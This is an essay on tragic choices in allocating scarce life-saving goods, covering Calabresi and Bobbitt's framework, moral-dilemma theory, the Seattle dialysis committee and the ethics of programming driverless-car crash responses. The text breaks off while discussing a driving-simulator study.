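# Tragic Choices in Automated Decision-Making and Whether Machines Should Make Them

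## What makes a choice tragic

A choice is tragic when somebody must suffer a grave loss and every way of choosing that person violates a value the society holds. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, established the term in law and public policy. Software now plays a part in some of these choices, such as how to rank patients for scarce treatment or where to steer a car that cannot avoid hitting someone.

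Suppose two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, reach a hospital in respiratory failure. Each will probably die without a ventilator, and the hospital has only one free. The doctor on duty would normally owe both of them an attempt to save their lives, but she can make it for only one. She could treat whoever arrived first, whoever has the better odds, or the younger patient, or she could toss a coin. There is a case for each option and an objection to each. Treating whoever arrived first favours people who live near a hospital, and going by the odds means turning away the sicker patient. Going by age treats an old person's life as worth less, and tossing a coin means ignoring everything the doctor knows.

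### The conflict within a society

Calabresi and Bobbitt place the tragedy in the society more than in the doctor. Every society has values by which it allots scarce goods, and most also profess that each human life has a worth no one may bargain away. These rarely conflict over ordinary goods. But when the scarce good keeps people alive, any method of allotting it amounts to deciding that certain people will die, which the society can't reconcile with what it says about the worth of each of them. Kirkus Reviews' *Tragic Choices*, a review from the year the book was published, describes these as decisions that test the values a society lives by, and adds that most of the book's examples come from medical technology. *Reviews* (1981), a law journal's review section, quotes the book's question of "how the world decides that suffering shall come to some people and not others."

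Calabresi and Bobbitt split such a choice into two decisions. The first-order determination is how much of the scarce good to provide, or how much harm to tolerate. The second-order determination is who receives the good or bears the harm. For ventilators, the first is how many machines to buy and how many staff to train to run them, and the second is which patient gets the last one. Likewise, a country that permits fast driving accepts some number of deaths a year, and its road design, vehicle standards and traffic law then strongly influence whether the people killed are drivers, passengers, cyclists or pedestrians.

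The split matters because the doctor's shortage is partly somebody else's decision. She can't get a second ventilator that night, but she usually has only one because the country spent the money elsewhere. A country that makes that choice while calling life priceless has in effect put a price on it.

### The conflict within one person

Philosophers who write about tragic choices usually have moral dilemmas in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a dilemma as a situation in which morality requires a person to do each of two things, she can do each but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition excludes many moral conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. One ought to repay debts and to protect people from harm, but protecting people plainly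 matters more here, so the conflict is not a dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a harder case, in which a wartime student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. It is much less obvious that either of his duties overrides the other.

If neither duty overrides the other, the one the student neglects still applies afterwards. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the obligation or justified regret that persists after even the best available choice.

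The best-known argument for remainders comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, which reprints his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". Williams compares moral conflict with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Suppose a man believes that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that this politician is a Conservative. He then learns that no such minister is a Conservative. The discovery by itself weakens at least one of the beliefs, and once he has decided which is false, he no longer holds it. Now suppose an Australian wants both a wintry Christmas in Austria and the hot Christmas of his birthplace. Learning that he can't have both doesn't weaken either desire. If he goes to Austria, the wish for home may come back as regret, and having had the wish is enough to explain the regret.

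Williams argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. A person torn between two obligations tries to act for the best while still acknowledging both, rather than looking for a mistaken one to discard. Afterwards she may regret neglecting one of them, or try to make it up to the person she let down. His extreme example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter to further the expedition against Troy, and who lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty." Williams thinks moral conflict is in one respect harder to deal with than conflict of desire. A man can train himself to want less, but he can't decide to have fewer obligations, because a moral claim is by its nature something he may not ignore.

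On this view, the doctor who gives the ventilator to the younger patient still owed the older one something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections to treating her regret as proof of this. The first is that the argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will rightly feel intense regret without thinking she did wrong. The doctor's feelings therefore show a dilemma only if remorse, which includes the belief that one did wrong, is fitting, and whether she did wrong is the point in dispute. The second objection is that even blameless people can naturally feel guilt. A careful driver who kills a child on a sledge that shot out in front of him will feel guilty, and most people would find it strange if he didn't.

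Williams has a partial answer. Somebody who breaks a promise for good reasons may regret having broken it, and distress at another's pain cannot explain that regret, because it depends on the thought that promises bind. This shows that some regrets have moral content, but not that the promise still bound the person who broke it. Fives (2024) similarly objects in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. The case for remainders therefore needs more support than the feelings alone.

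John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarizes two reasons the American philosopher Lisa Tessman gives for why choices can be tragic, then builds on them to argue for delegating such choices to machines. The first is that values are plural. In *Rocks and Hard Places*, Tessman gives the example of someone who must tell the truth about what a friend did and must also be loyal to the friend. Honesty and loyalty are different kinds of value, so being honest doesn't make up for the disloyalty. The second is that each person is unique, an idea for which Danaher cites the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. If each person is distinct and equally valuable, nobody can discharge a duty to one by doing something for another.

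The two grounds cover different versions of the ventilator case. If the patients are alike in every respect a doctor could care about, saving either one serves the same value, saving life, so plurality of values doesn't apply. Only the uniqueness of persons explains why a loss remains whichever patient is saved. If one patient is 80 and the other 50, plurality of values also applies, because the number of years saved competes with the equal standing of the two people.

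Tessman thinks only some conflicts leave this kind of debt. She separates negotiable requirements, where some other good can make up for the breach, from non-negotiable ones. According to a review of her 2015 book *Moral Failure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a requirement is non-negotiable when it concerns a value that has no substitute and when breaking it imposes "a cost that no one should have to bear." She uses Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities central to human dignity to set the threshold. Dying for lack of a ventilator surely meets it, unlike missing a lunch date.

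### Where the two senses part

Both senses apply at once at a hospital bedside, so they are easy to confuse. Sartre's student faces a dilemma, but no institution is allotting a scarce public good. When a health ministry sets its budget for ventilators, one official forecasts demand, another proposes a figure and a legislature votes on it. The society has then decided that some patients will go without, though perhaps none of the officials or legislators faces two binding duties and can meet only one.

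The theory of dilemmas fits such cases badly. Its standard descriptions involve a single agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on one view a group can have obligations only if it has, or should have, a central standpoint from which it decides. A hospital may have such a standpoint, but a country hardly has one when its road risks result from the separate decisions of carmakers, insurers, regulators and courts. Remainders also differ between individuals and institutions. The doctor can feel regret. An institution can apologise or pay compensation, but any regret has to be felt by particular people, and it may be unclear who they are.

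### Whether dilemmas exist

Kant, Mill and the twentieth-century moral philosopher W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. One way of defending the assumption starts from the principle that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. Let $A$ stand for saving the first patient and $B$ for saving the second, and write $O$ for "the doctor ought to" and $C$ for "the doctor can". The supposed dilemma is then

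$$OA, \quad OB, \quad \neg C(A \wedge B).$$

The agglomeration principle, that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, then yields $O(A \wedge B)$. But the doctor can't do both, so "ought implies can" yields $\neg O(A \wedge B)$. The opponent of dilemmas avoids this contradiction by rejecting $OA$ or $OB$ and concluding that the doctor never had both duties.

Williams rejects agglomeration instead. Tom may want to marry Susan and also want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and two courses of action may each be advisable even when taking both is not. Likewise, the doctor thinks that she ought to save each patient, and can save each, but doesn't think that she ought to save both. Williams admits that he cannot conclusively disprove agglomeration. He claims only that it is not self-evident and that moral thought looks more realistic without it.

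Tessman rejects the principle that "ought implies can." In her example, a fictional version of events during Hurricane Katrina, a doctor in a flooded hospital can either kill her remaining patients without their consent or leave them to die slowly and alone. The doctor takes the course she is confident is better. Tessman holds that she has still done wrong, though nobody can blame her, because people can be blamed only for wrongs they could have avoided. Replying to critics in *Moral Failure* (2016), Tessman explains that people grasp such requirements by intuition, as "I must" and "I can't" together, and that deliberate reasoning would have screened them out. An opponent will answer that reasoning is supposed to screen out such intuitions. Tessman grants that leaving them unquestioned is dangerous, since ideology can shape them.

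Another version of the argument avoids both replies. Suppose that whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. Saving the second patient means not saving the first. So if the doctor ought to save the second, she ought not to save the first, and saving the first is both required and forbidden. This derivation uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its premises as harder to deny. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that obligation extends to consequences, but unless they have a reason other than the dilemmas themselves, the two sides are at a standoff.

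Opponents say the doctor must save one patient or the other. That sounds right for a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, since few would say she does wrong, whichever she picks. It sounds less convincing when every option is itself morally forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard makes Sophie name which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. A car that will injure somebody whichever way it turns seems closer to Sophie's position than to the swimmer's.

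The other denial comes from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. A consequentialist can grant that the doctor's duties conflict and then weigh them. One common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than one year. If the ventilator would bring the younger patient 20 QALYs and the older one 5, the duty to the younger outweighs the other, and no duty to the older patient remains. Regret may be a healthy habit in doctors, but on this view it doesn't mean they have left a duty unmet.

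Tessman replies that the sum depends on two assumptions she rejects: that one measure captures everything at stake, and that a gain on one side can fully make up for a loss on the other. She can accept the doctor's arithmetic as a guide to action, but in *The Questions of Plural and Conflicting Demands* (2016) she objects to calling the best option the right one, because the best option available may still not be good enough. Danaher offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that values are plural or that persons are irreplaceable. He thinks it may be enough that these things seem true to people, or that people are unsure, since the doubt will stay with them after they choose. This argument establishes a psychological burden, which consequentialists never denied, but not the wrong to the patient that Danaher needs to show.

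Calabresi and Bobbitt's sense of "tragic" requires only that a society's values clash when it allocates what people need to survive. Those values can clash even if the true moral theory would rank them clearly, so the definition does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

### What a machine may do

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to decide, or help decide, a particular case. The system can play at least three roles, and in each it affects the second-order determination, which is who gets the scarce resource. It doesn't affect the supply, since a hospital with one free ventilator has only one whatever the software does.

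A machine may advise a doctor by estimating each patient's chance of survival, leaving her to decide who gets the ventilator. Danaher cites research on "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation to save effort. If the doctor never departs from the estimate, her role has become a formality.

A machine may instead apply a rule that people wrote. Suppose a committee decides that the ventilator goes to the patient with the better score on a set of organ-function tests, and that a random draw breaks ties. The machine reads the test results and assigns the ventilator. Here the committee made the tragic choice, perhaps months earlier and without knowing who the patients would be. Anyone who objects can read the rule and argue with the committee.

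A machine may instead act on a policy learned from data. Developers train a model on the records of past patients, with a target such as survival to discharge, and the model ranks the two new arrivals by patterns that no one wrote down. People still chose the records and the target, but they may not be able to say in advance whom the model will favour, or why. Danaher traces the worry about responsibility for such systems to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued that people used to attribute a machine's errors to its designers because the designers controlled how it operated, and that this link weakens when a machine learns from experience.

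One product can combine these roles. A car might use a learned model to detect pedestrians and a written rule to brake for them. An error by the model can then determine who gets hurt, even though the rule applies equally to everyone.

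## How societies have made tragic choices

Societies made tragic choices long before they had software. Calabresi examined how they did so in the 1973 Fels Lectures on public policy, which became *Tragic Choices*, his book with Bobbitt. They distinguish four basic procedures: a market, an accountable political process, a lottery, and custom that develops without anyone openly deciding. To compare them, suppose a town has ten places for a treatment and forty patients who will die without it.

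### The four procedures

In a market, patients bid for treatment and the ten highest bidders get the places. The seller needs to know only what each patient will pay. This protects individual choice, because each patient judges what the treatment is worth to him and no official has to compare one life with another. High bids also give somebody a reason to open an eleventh place, so a market can increase the supply as well as divide it. But the market is unequal, because richer patients can bid more. A patient with \$1 million may bid \$200,000, while a patient with \$10,000 can't bid more than \$10,000, however much he wants to live.

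When organs are sold, inequality affects the seller too. People who sell a kidney to a stranger are likely to be extremely poor, and *Is It Ethical for Patients with Renal Disease to Purchase Kidneys* disputes that someone in a Calcutta slum makes such a sale freely. On that view, even a buyer who pays a fair price exploits the seller's desperation.

Under an accountable political process, officials who answer to voters decide, either case by case or by writing a rule. They can draw on survival statistics, expert testimony and complaints from the public. The public keeps control because people who dislike the rule can argue against it and vote out whoever wrote it. But the officials have to explain their decisions, and in these cases any reason they give ranks people. If the town council gives the first places to parents of young children, every childless adult learns that the council would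 let them die first. The council could avoid ranking anyone by paying for forty places, so it is strongly tempted to spend more.

With a lottery, nobody picks the ten patients, but somebody has to decide to hold the draw and who may enter it. Elster, in *Taming Chance*, points out that many different people can make that decision: a divorcing couple may agree to toss a coin for custody of their children, and hospital administrators may decide to allot kidneys by lot. The organisers need no information about the patients beyond their eligibility. Each patient has the same one-in-four chance, which protects equality about as well as any procedure can. The price is everything the organisers know and ignore. Suppose ten of the patients would live 20 more years with treatment and the other thirty would live 4. Treating the first ten would gain 200 years of life, but a draw would gain on average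 only

$$10 \times \frac{10 \times 20 + 30 \times 4}{40} = 80.$$

*One and done?*, an article on repeated access to scarce medical resources, raises a related objection. It argues that lotteries may be the least unfair method when all the entrants are equally deserving, but that randomizing only hides a difficult choice when nobody has established that they are. The organisers could reply that a patient who would live 20 years is no more deserving than one who would live 4. That is a respectable position, but holding a lottery doesn't excuse them from defending it.

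Custom is the hardest procedure to observe, because nobody in particular decides. Suppose each of the town's doctors gradually comes to regard patients over 65 as unsuited to the treatment, influenced by training, colleagues' habits and a few remembered bad outcomes. No committee adopted an age limit, so nobody has had to defend one, and the town can keep saying that every life is priceless. This harms older patients, because they have no rule to challenge and the doctors' habit may come from prejudice as easily as from experience.

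Custom can settle the first-order determination as well. Hackney (2014) recounts a parable from Calabresi's later work, in which an evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable. In return, 1,000 people a year, chosen at random, will die horribly. Calabresi compares the gift to the car. The bargain is repellent when offered openly, but people accept a similar one every day and tend to avoid thinking about the people injured and killed for their convenience.

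### Markets that correct for wealth

Calabresi and Bobbitt also consider modified versions of these procedures. The main complaint against the market is that the rich outbid the poor, so an obvious fix is to reduce the influence of money. The town could charge each patient 10 percent of a year's income, so that someone earning \$20,000 pays \$2,000 and someone earning \$500,000 pays \$50,000. This reduces the advantage of the rich but doesn't eliminate it, because paying \$2,000 may leave the poorer patient unable to pay her rent, while the richer one loses only some savings.

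The town could instead give everyone 100 points, forbid trading them and let patients bid. Wealth would then play no part, but the method works badly when everyone's life is at stake. Nearly all forty patients would bid all 100 points, and the town would have to break the tie by drawing lots. Points are more useful for sharing out a burden that is harder on some people than on others. If an army needs recruits, a man with a sick parent might spend most of his points to avoid service, while another man would hardly mind going. The army could learn from their bids how much each man minds serving, which a draft board would struggle to find out.

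Calabresi kept to this approach in later work. According to a Cato Institute review of his book on the future of law and economics, he considers human organs among the goods "loathsome to allocate" through a highly unequal distribution of wealth. Poor people may be unable to buy an organ and may also be eager to sell their own. For such goods he recommends "modified market structures" and "modified command structures", though he admits the line between them is fine.

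Somebody still has to decide how much inequality to correct. Hackney traces a general version of this point through Calabresi's writing. What counts as wealth depends on what people want, which in turn depends on what they started with. So nobody can call a market's result efficient without first judging whether the starting positions were acceptable. A modified market therefore depends on a political decision about fairness, although the council may find a scale of charges easier to debate than a list of patients.

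### Juries and other aresponsible agencies

The political process also has a modified form, which Calabresi and Bobbitt call the "aresponsible agency", a body that decides individual cases without having to give reasons or answer for the result. Their standard example is the jury, whose members come from the general public and return a verdict without explaining it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard cases and free-agent jurors* contrasts jurors with judges, who must consider how a decision will affect the whole legal system. Jurors concentrate on the case before them, and many never sit on another.

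Giving no reasons can protect a town's claim to value everyone equally, which a published rule would damage. Suppose most people in the town privately think that a mother of three should get the treatment before a man without dependants. If the council makes this a written rule, it tells all childless residents, including the healthy ones, that their lives count for less. Now suppose a panel of residents hears about both patients and chooses the mother without explaining why. The man is no better off, but the panel has not announced a general ranking. Other childless people can assume that something particular about the two patients decided the case, so the town has acted on its preference without giving up its claim.

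Juries do something similar when they award damages for a death. According to the Cato Institute review, Calabresi thinks people take offence at seeing a price put on life or limb, and he calls that offence a moral cost. Societies tolerate the expense of personal injury litigation partly because it reduces this offence. A statute that fixed compensation at \$1 million for every death would save a great deal in legal fees, but it would put a price on everyone's life in advance, whereas a jury prices one person's life after the death.

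Calabresi and Bobbitt count honesty among the values a society can lose in this way. The panel lets residents act on a preference while denying that they hold it. The man it turned down can't find out whether it rejected him because he had no children or because of his race, and a company that kept its algorithm secret would leave him in the same position. Silence can also hide the link between the two determinations. A doctor might tell a patient of 70 that the treatment wouldn't suit him, when in fact the clinic has too few places. If he accepts this as a medical fact, he has no reason to demand more places.

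Equal treatment also suffers. The asbestos company Johns-Manville faced thousands of injury claims, so its lawyers presented the same evidence to several mock juries. Reason's *To Err Is…* (1988) reports that the verdicts ranged from no liability to huge awards. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews some twenty experiments on punitive damages by Cass Sunstein and colleagues. The mock jurors shared moral intuitions about how badly a defendant had behaved but set erratic amounts of money, and deliberating made the amounts larger and more variable.

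These experiments apply only imperfectly to choosing between patients. If jurors agree about the wrongdoing but not about the damages, much of the difficulty may lie in turning a moral judgement into dollars, which a panel choosing between two patients never has to do. The asbestos trials are more worrying, because those juries disagreed even on whether the company was liable. In a hospital, such variation would make a patient's survival depend on which panel decided the case, as in a lottery but without a promise of equal odds.

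There are other reasons to doubt the jury as a model. In *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, Solomon (2014) challenges the conventional case for letting juries decide injury claims, after earlier finding the political case unconvincing. Jurors may also be troubled by their decisions even when the public doesn't blame them. Reason quotes a juror from a tobacco trial who lay awake wondering whether he had done something wrong. Although Calabresi and Bobbitt's defence doesn't require juries to be accurate or jurors to be at ease, it does require that outsiders be unable to infer a rule from the decisions, and a rule becomes easier to infer as decisions accumulate.

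### Why societies keep changing procedure

Calabresi and Bobbitt conclude that no procedure stays acceptable. According to Kirkus Reviews, they find each of the four procedures untenable, consider mixtures of them, and decide that the most common pattern is a cycle in which people adopt a method, challenge it because it conflicts with some value, reform it, and then challenge the reform.

The town with ten places could go through such a cycle. It begins with a market, and after a few years everyone knows of a teacher who died because a banker outbid her. The council takes over and publishes criteria, and the people at the bottom of its list protest. It then passes the cases to a panel that gives no reasons, but a local newspaper works out whom the panel prefers. So the council tries a lottery, and the last place goes to a man with months to live while a woman who could have lived for decades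 is turned away. Some residents then ask whether the town should let patients pay again.

Each time the council changes its procedure, it protects the value that suffered most under the previous one. It could have predicted the harm the new procedure would cause, but a predicted harm influences people less than the death of a named person from that harm.

Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), in *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise*, think this movement can be rational. They take two policy goals from Calabresi and Bobbitt: to limit the tragedy, and to deal with what remains in the least offensive way. When officials allot kidneys from dead donors, efficiency serves the first goal because kidneys and their recipients survive longer. Equality serves the second, and the prevailing American approach put equality first by serving patients in order of arrival. No policy can fully satisfy both values.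 They argue that compromise is the proper response when people can't meet all their obligations and it would be wrong to neglect some entirely for the sake of others. A single policy can include the compromise, or it can happen over time, with one policy favouring equality and the next favouring efficiency.

Compromise over time has a drawback that they may underrate. Each value gets priority in turn, but patients don't live through the whole cycle. An older man who misses out on a kidney in a decade when efficiency has priority gains nothing when equality has priority in the next. If people are irreplaceable, as Tessman and Zagzebski hold, another patient's later transplant can't compensate him. A compromise within one policy, such as reserving some kidneys for those who have waited longest, at least gives him a chance while he is alive.

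The claim that every procedure eventually fails is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify when. The committee that Hoffmaster and Hooker studied had spent almost a decade trying to revise kidney allocation, which could equally reflect a slow cycle or ordinary inertia. Cycles also occur outside the allocation of scarce goods. In an essay on penal reform, Schwartz describes how rehabilitation replaced retribution as the main aim of punishment, and how retribution later returned. Indeterminate sentences replaced flat ones, which later came back with reductions for good behaviour. Perhaps officials alternate between approaches in any field where they must serve competing values, in which case the cycles are real but scarcity doesn't explain them.

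### The Seattle committee

We can test these ideas against an actual shortage in the history of kidney dialysis. A dialysis machine, or artificial kidney, filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Early machines could not keep a patient alive for long because each connection destroyed two blood vessels. In Seattle, Belding Scribner solved this problem with a permanent U-shaped tube that joined an artery to a vein in the arm or leg. Doctors could then connect the same patient repeatedly, as Sanford describes in *What Scribner Wrought*.

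Scribner's tube let people live with a disease that had been fatal, provided they had regular dialysis. Nobody had needed to choose among these patients before, because all of them would die. But Seattle's new dialysis centre had very few places, and in the summer of 1961 a committee began to draw up guidelines for choosing who would get them.

The local medical society and hospital council appointed the committee's seven anonymous members: a minister, a lawyer, a businessman, a homemaker, a labour leader and two physicians. Doctors first screened out anyone medically unsuitable for dialysis. Each month the committee received the charts of perhaps a dozen people who had passed and picked one or two for treatment, and the others died.

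The members considered drawing lots and treating people in order of arrival, then settled on social worth. They looked at age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation, emotional stability and likely future contribution to society. They had no systematic way to weigh these factors against each other, and debated each case.

In November 1962 the journalist Shana Alexander described the committee in a *Life* magazine article titled "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies". The article, as reproduced by NephJC, introduces John Myers, a married 37-year-old office worker who had felt fine until two years earlier. Critics objected that the committee was enforcing white middle-class values. According to Proto (2020), it favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. A 1968 article in the UCLA Law Review remarked that "the Pacific Northwest is no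 place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, the author of *Walden*, never married and lived alone for two years in a cabin he had built.

The publicity astonished Scribner. Proto quotes him defending the committee as a "fairly reasonable and simple solution to an impossibly difficult problem". But the doctors had already judged every candidate suitable for dialysis, which removed much of the medical reason for preferring one patient to another. A lottery at that stage would probably have saved about as many lives. The committee mostly added its opinion of how people ought to live. The best argument for the committee is that it could consider dependants, since saving a parent also spares the children a loss, but that doesn't justify counting net worth.

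The committee was close to an aresponsible agency. Its members were anonymous, answered to no voters and followed no published rule. It differed from a jury in that the same people met month after month. A single decision to favour a married man over a bachelor shows very little, but when one committee makes such choices repeatedly, an observer can work out the rule. Once Alexander had described the deliberations, silence no longer gave the committee much protection, because people could see its preferences and it had no public argument for them.

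### What Congress changed in 1972

Members of every Congress between 1965 and 1972 introduced a bill to expand treatment, according to the Baker Institute's *Fifty Years of a National Program for the Treatment of Kidney Failure*. An expert committee reviewed the government's growing obligations in 1967, and supporters once staged a dialysis session before the House Ways and Means Committee. They succeeded through a last-minute Senate amendment to a Social Security bill, which became law on 30 October 1972. Fox and Swazey report that under the new law Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, covered dialysis and transplants for more than 90 percent of the population. The Seattle committee and the few others like it disbanded.

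The *Life* article exposed an unacceptable procedure, but that only partly explains why Congress abolished it ten years later. *Valuing Lives* (Rettig, 1976) describes a long debate about money. Everyone understood that paying for treatment was the critical issue, and many people strongly resisted a larger federal role. Dialysis machines were also becoming cheaper and more widely available. Scribner thought the country had not faced the question of how to choose patients. In 1971, after a patient named Ernie Crowfeather succeeded in "beating the system", Scribner said this showed that "we're not ready to handle the problem of priorities and selection."

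In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, Congress changed the first-order determination, which is how many places to provide. The committee had taken that number as given and made only the second-order determination of who would fill them. Congress paid for so many places that, for most patients, nobody had to make that choice any more. A small part of it remained in the eligibility rules, because the law didn't cover everyone.

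The scarcity moved to the federal budget. Blagg (1985), in *Chronic renal failure*, reports that by 1983 the programme had 70,000 patients and cost \$2 billion, and that the funding affected which treatments patients received. Money spent on dialysis was no longer available for people with other fatal diseases, and Congress gave them no comparable entitlement. Those people went without treatment because of the decision to fund dialysis, although no committee had reviewed their cases.

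Calabresi has worried for much of his career that societies will spend millions to rescue identified people in immediate danger, although the same money spent on general safety would save more lives. A society that claims life is beyond price finds it horrible to refuse someone like John Myers, whose name and age it knows. Deciding not to build a crash barrier is much easier, because nobody can say whom the barrier would have saved. Paying for dialysis let Americans stop choosing among identified patients, partly at the expense of others whom nobody could identify.

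Scarcity also reappeared in transplantation. Congress could pay for as many dialysis machines as manufacturers would build, but it couldn't buy kidneys from dead donors. Dialysis kept alive people who would once have died quickly, and many of them joined the waiting list for a transplant. Nearly 85,000 Americans were on the list by the time officials were considering a plan that favoured longer survival. Supporters estimated that the plan would add 15,223 years of life annually. Most of the benefit was likely to go to younger patients, and critics called the plan age discrimination.

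The episode also weakens the case for keeping such choices secret, because secrecy about who gets treatment can help keep treatment scarce. If Seattle's doctors had described the rejected patients as medically unsuitable, they would have spared the public some distress and the committee much criticism. But they would also have hidden the shortage, and supporters of federal funding would have lost one of their most vivid arguments.

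### Objections to the book

Kirkus Reviews complained that Calabresi had no theoretical framework for dealing with the tension between a society's values and its methods. The Seattle case partly supports this complaint. If *Tragic Choices* had existed in 1961, its readers could have predicted that the committee would come under attack, but not whether a lottery would be better, since the book criticizes lotteries too. Hoffmaster and Hooker do find the two policy goals useful in practice. They use them to assess rival plans for allocating kidneys and prefer one that combines equal opportunity with "fair innings", the idea that everyone has a claim to a normal span of life. But they had to add their own account of compromise to reach that conclusion, so the book gives more guidance than Kirkus Reviews suggested, but less than a policymaker would want.

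The same reviewer objected that Calabresi never asked, as the social critic Ivan Illich had, whether a society should reject some technologies because they create new scarcities and inequalities. Dialysis is a good example, because there was nothing to ration until Scribner's tube worked. But rejecting the tube would have made the patients equal only by letting all of them die, with no apparent benefit to those the committee turned down. Illich's question has more force when a government is deciding whether to fund research into an expensive treatment or spend the money on prevention. That is a first-order determination, and Calabresi and Bobbitt's framework allows for it even if they didn't pursue it.

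In *The Frontiersmen* (1981), Elliott reviewed *Tragic Choices* alongside a book on contracts. He found both impenetrable in places, with footnotes clearer than their text, and called their subject matter dauntingly wide. That breadth might weaken the argument, though the style doesn't. Someone who looks at enough fields in enough countries will always find a procedure that people have recently abandoned, so examples of change are weak evidence that change is inevitable. A stronger test would take one life-saving good and follow every procedure for allotting it from adoption onward, including the procedures that lasted.

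Hackney describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the historian Morton Horwitz criticised Calabresi's work as a whole, accusing him of trading justice against efficiency. Calabresi denied it, and said that efficiency and distribution were both means to a just society. He later wrote that a great increase in life-years for the very rich, achieved by shortening the lives of the very poor, "is not a gain." That rules out an unmodified market for scarce treatment, but doesn't establish how far to modify it. Calabresi doubted that an open society needed a precise list of goals, and named only the poor and the elderly as people whom societies generally want to protect. Protecting the elderly would favour the 80-year-old of the two ventilator patients, while a doctor who counted years of life would choose the 50-year-old.

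## What changes when the response to a crash is programmed in advance

In 2020 Calabresi and the Italian jurist Enrico Al Mureden applied the idea of tragic choices to driverless cars. They began with the trolley problem, a thought experiment by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley's brakes fail, and it will kill five workmen unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Carmakers seem to face a similar choice, but their engineers have to make it before anyone is in danger.

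### From reflex to plan

A driver who swerves away from a lorry and hits a cyclist may be able to plead necessity. This defence covers people who do harm because a sudden danger to life or limb forces them to act at once. Calabresi and Al Mureden stress that such a driver can't plan her reaction. She acts alone and on instinct, and no legislature has to decide beforehand whether she should hit the lorry or the cyclist.

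A car's software may respond to a crash in an instant, but programmers wrote the logic behind the response months or years earlier, as *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) points out. They had time to study crash statistics and take advice. Calabresi and Al Mureden conclude that the response no longer falls under necessity. Experts can weigh its costs and benefits scientifically, guided by ethics committees, and legislators can then decide as they do in other fields where fundamental rights conflict, openly accepting that some people will lose their health or their lives. Crash programming is therefore a tragic choice like those societies already make, and the moral obstacle to driverless cars can be overcome.

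They find a precedent in the Ford Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. The plaintiffs accused Ford of putting the fuel tank where it was likely to explode in a collision. Ford answered that a safer design would have cost too much to be efficient. The court and the jury condemned this defence, and Ford had to pay punitive damages as well as compensation.

The case shows that manufacturers were making advance decisions about deaths long before cars had much software. It also suggests that people may object to such decisions, since the jury punished Ford for weighing costs against benefits beforehand, which is roughly what Calabresi and Al Mureden recommend. Their best answer is that Ford weighed its own production costs against other people's lives. A legislature comparing pedestrian deaths with passenger deaths has no such stake in the result, and voters can remove its members. A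 carmaker that wrote its own crash rule would be much closer to Ford's position, because only the passengers are its customers.

Another difficulty is that the argument supports a view about who should choose without establishing what they should choose. Calabresi and Al Mureden expect legislators to protect the greatest number of people, knowing that a much smaller number will suffer serious or fatal injuries. That principle doesn't follow from the fact that engineers plan ahead. In *Mobilità del futuro e funzione preventiva della responsabilità civile*, Albanese (2023) responds to Calabresi and Al Mureden's later book on driverless cars by asking whether the law may ever let an algorithm choose who lives and who dies. If it may, the software could apply the standard of necessity or some other ethical criterion.

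The defence of necessity is hard to build into software. A program could check that the danger is imminent, that no harmless manoeuvre is available, and that the harm it would cause is no greater than the harm it would prevent. But a driver's excuse that she had no time to think wouldn't apply, because the people who wrote the program did have time. The defence then rests on the comparison of harms, which somebody has to justify on its merits.

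Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even people who would divert the trolley should reject the greatest-number rule for cars. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road, and concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. On his view, a car that can't stop for five people should not mount the pavement and hit one. Legislators could adopt either rule after careful thought, so planning ahead does not settle the disagreement.

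Whichever rule is chosen, Calabresi and Al Mureden want victims to receive full compensation, even when the car met every legal standard. They discuss a fund that would automatically pay injured passengers, pedestrians and other bystanders, with manufacturers contributing in proportion to their market share. If a defensible choice still leaves a moral remainder, paying victims is one of the few ways an institution can act on it.

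### What drivers do and what they would choose

The argument holds only if reacting and deciding can produce different results. Lucifora, Grasso and colleagues (2020), in *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars*, compared the two in a virtual-reality driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each of the 84 participants drove along a road outside a city until a child suddenly crossed in front of the car. They could hit the child, swerve right into three pedestrians on the pavement, or left into two road workers. Later they faced a nearly identical scene in the city. This time the simulation stopped, the experimenter explained the three options, and the participants could think for as long as they liked.

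In the emergency, 92 percent hit the child. With time to think, 35 percent chose to hit the child, 61 percent the two workers and 4 percent the three pedestrians. Three quarters of those who chose the workers said they thought the child and the three pedestrians were a family and wanted to protect them. Just over half of those who chose the child cited traffic rules, for example that the child had not used a crossing.

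If deaths are what matter, thinking made things worse. The considered choices would kill an average of

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.61 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 3 = 1.69$$

people per crash, compared with about 1.1 for the emergency reactions.

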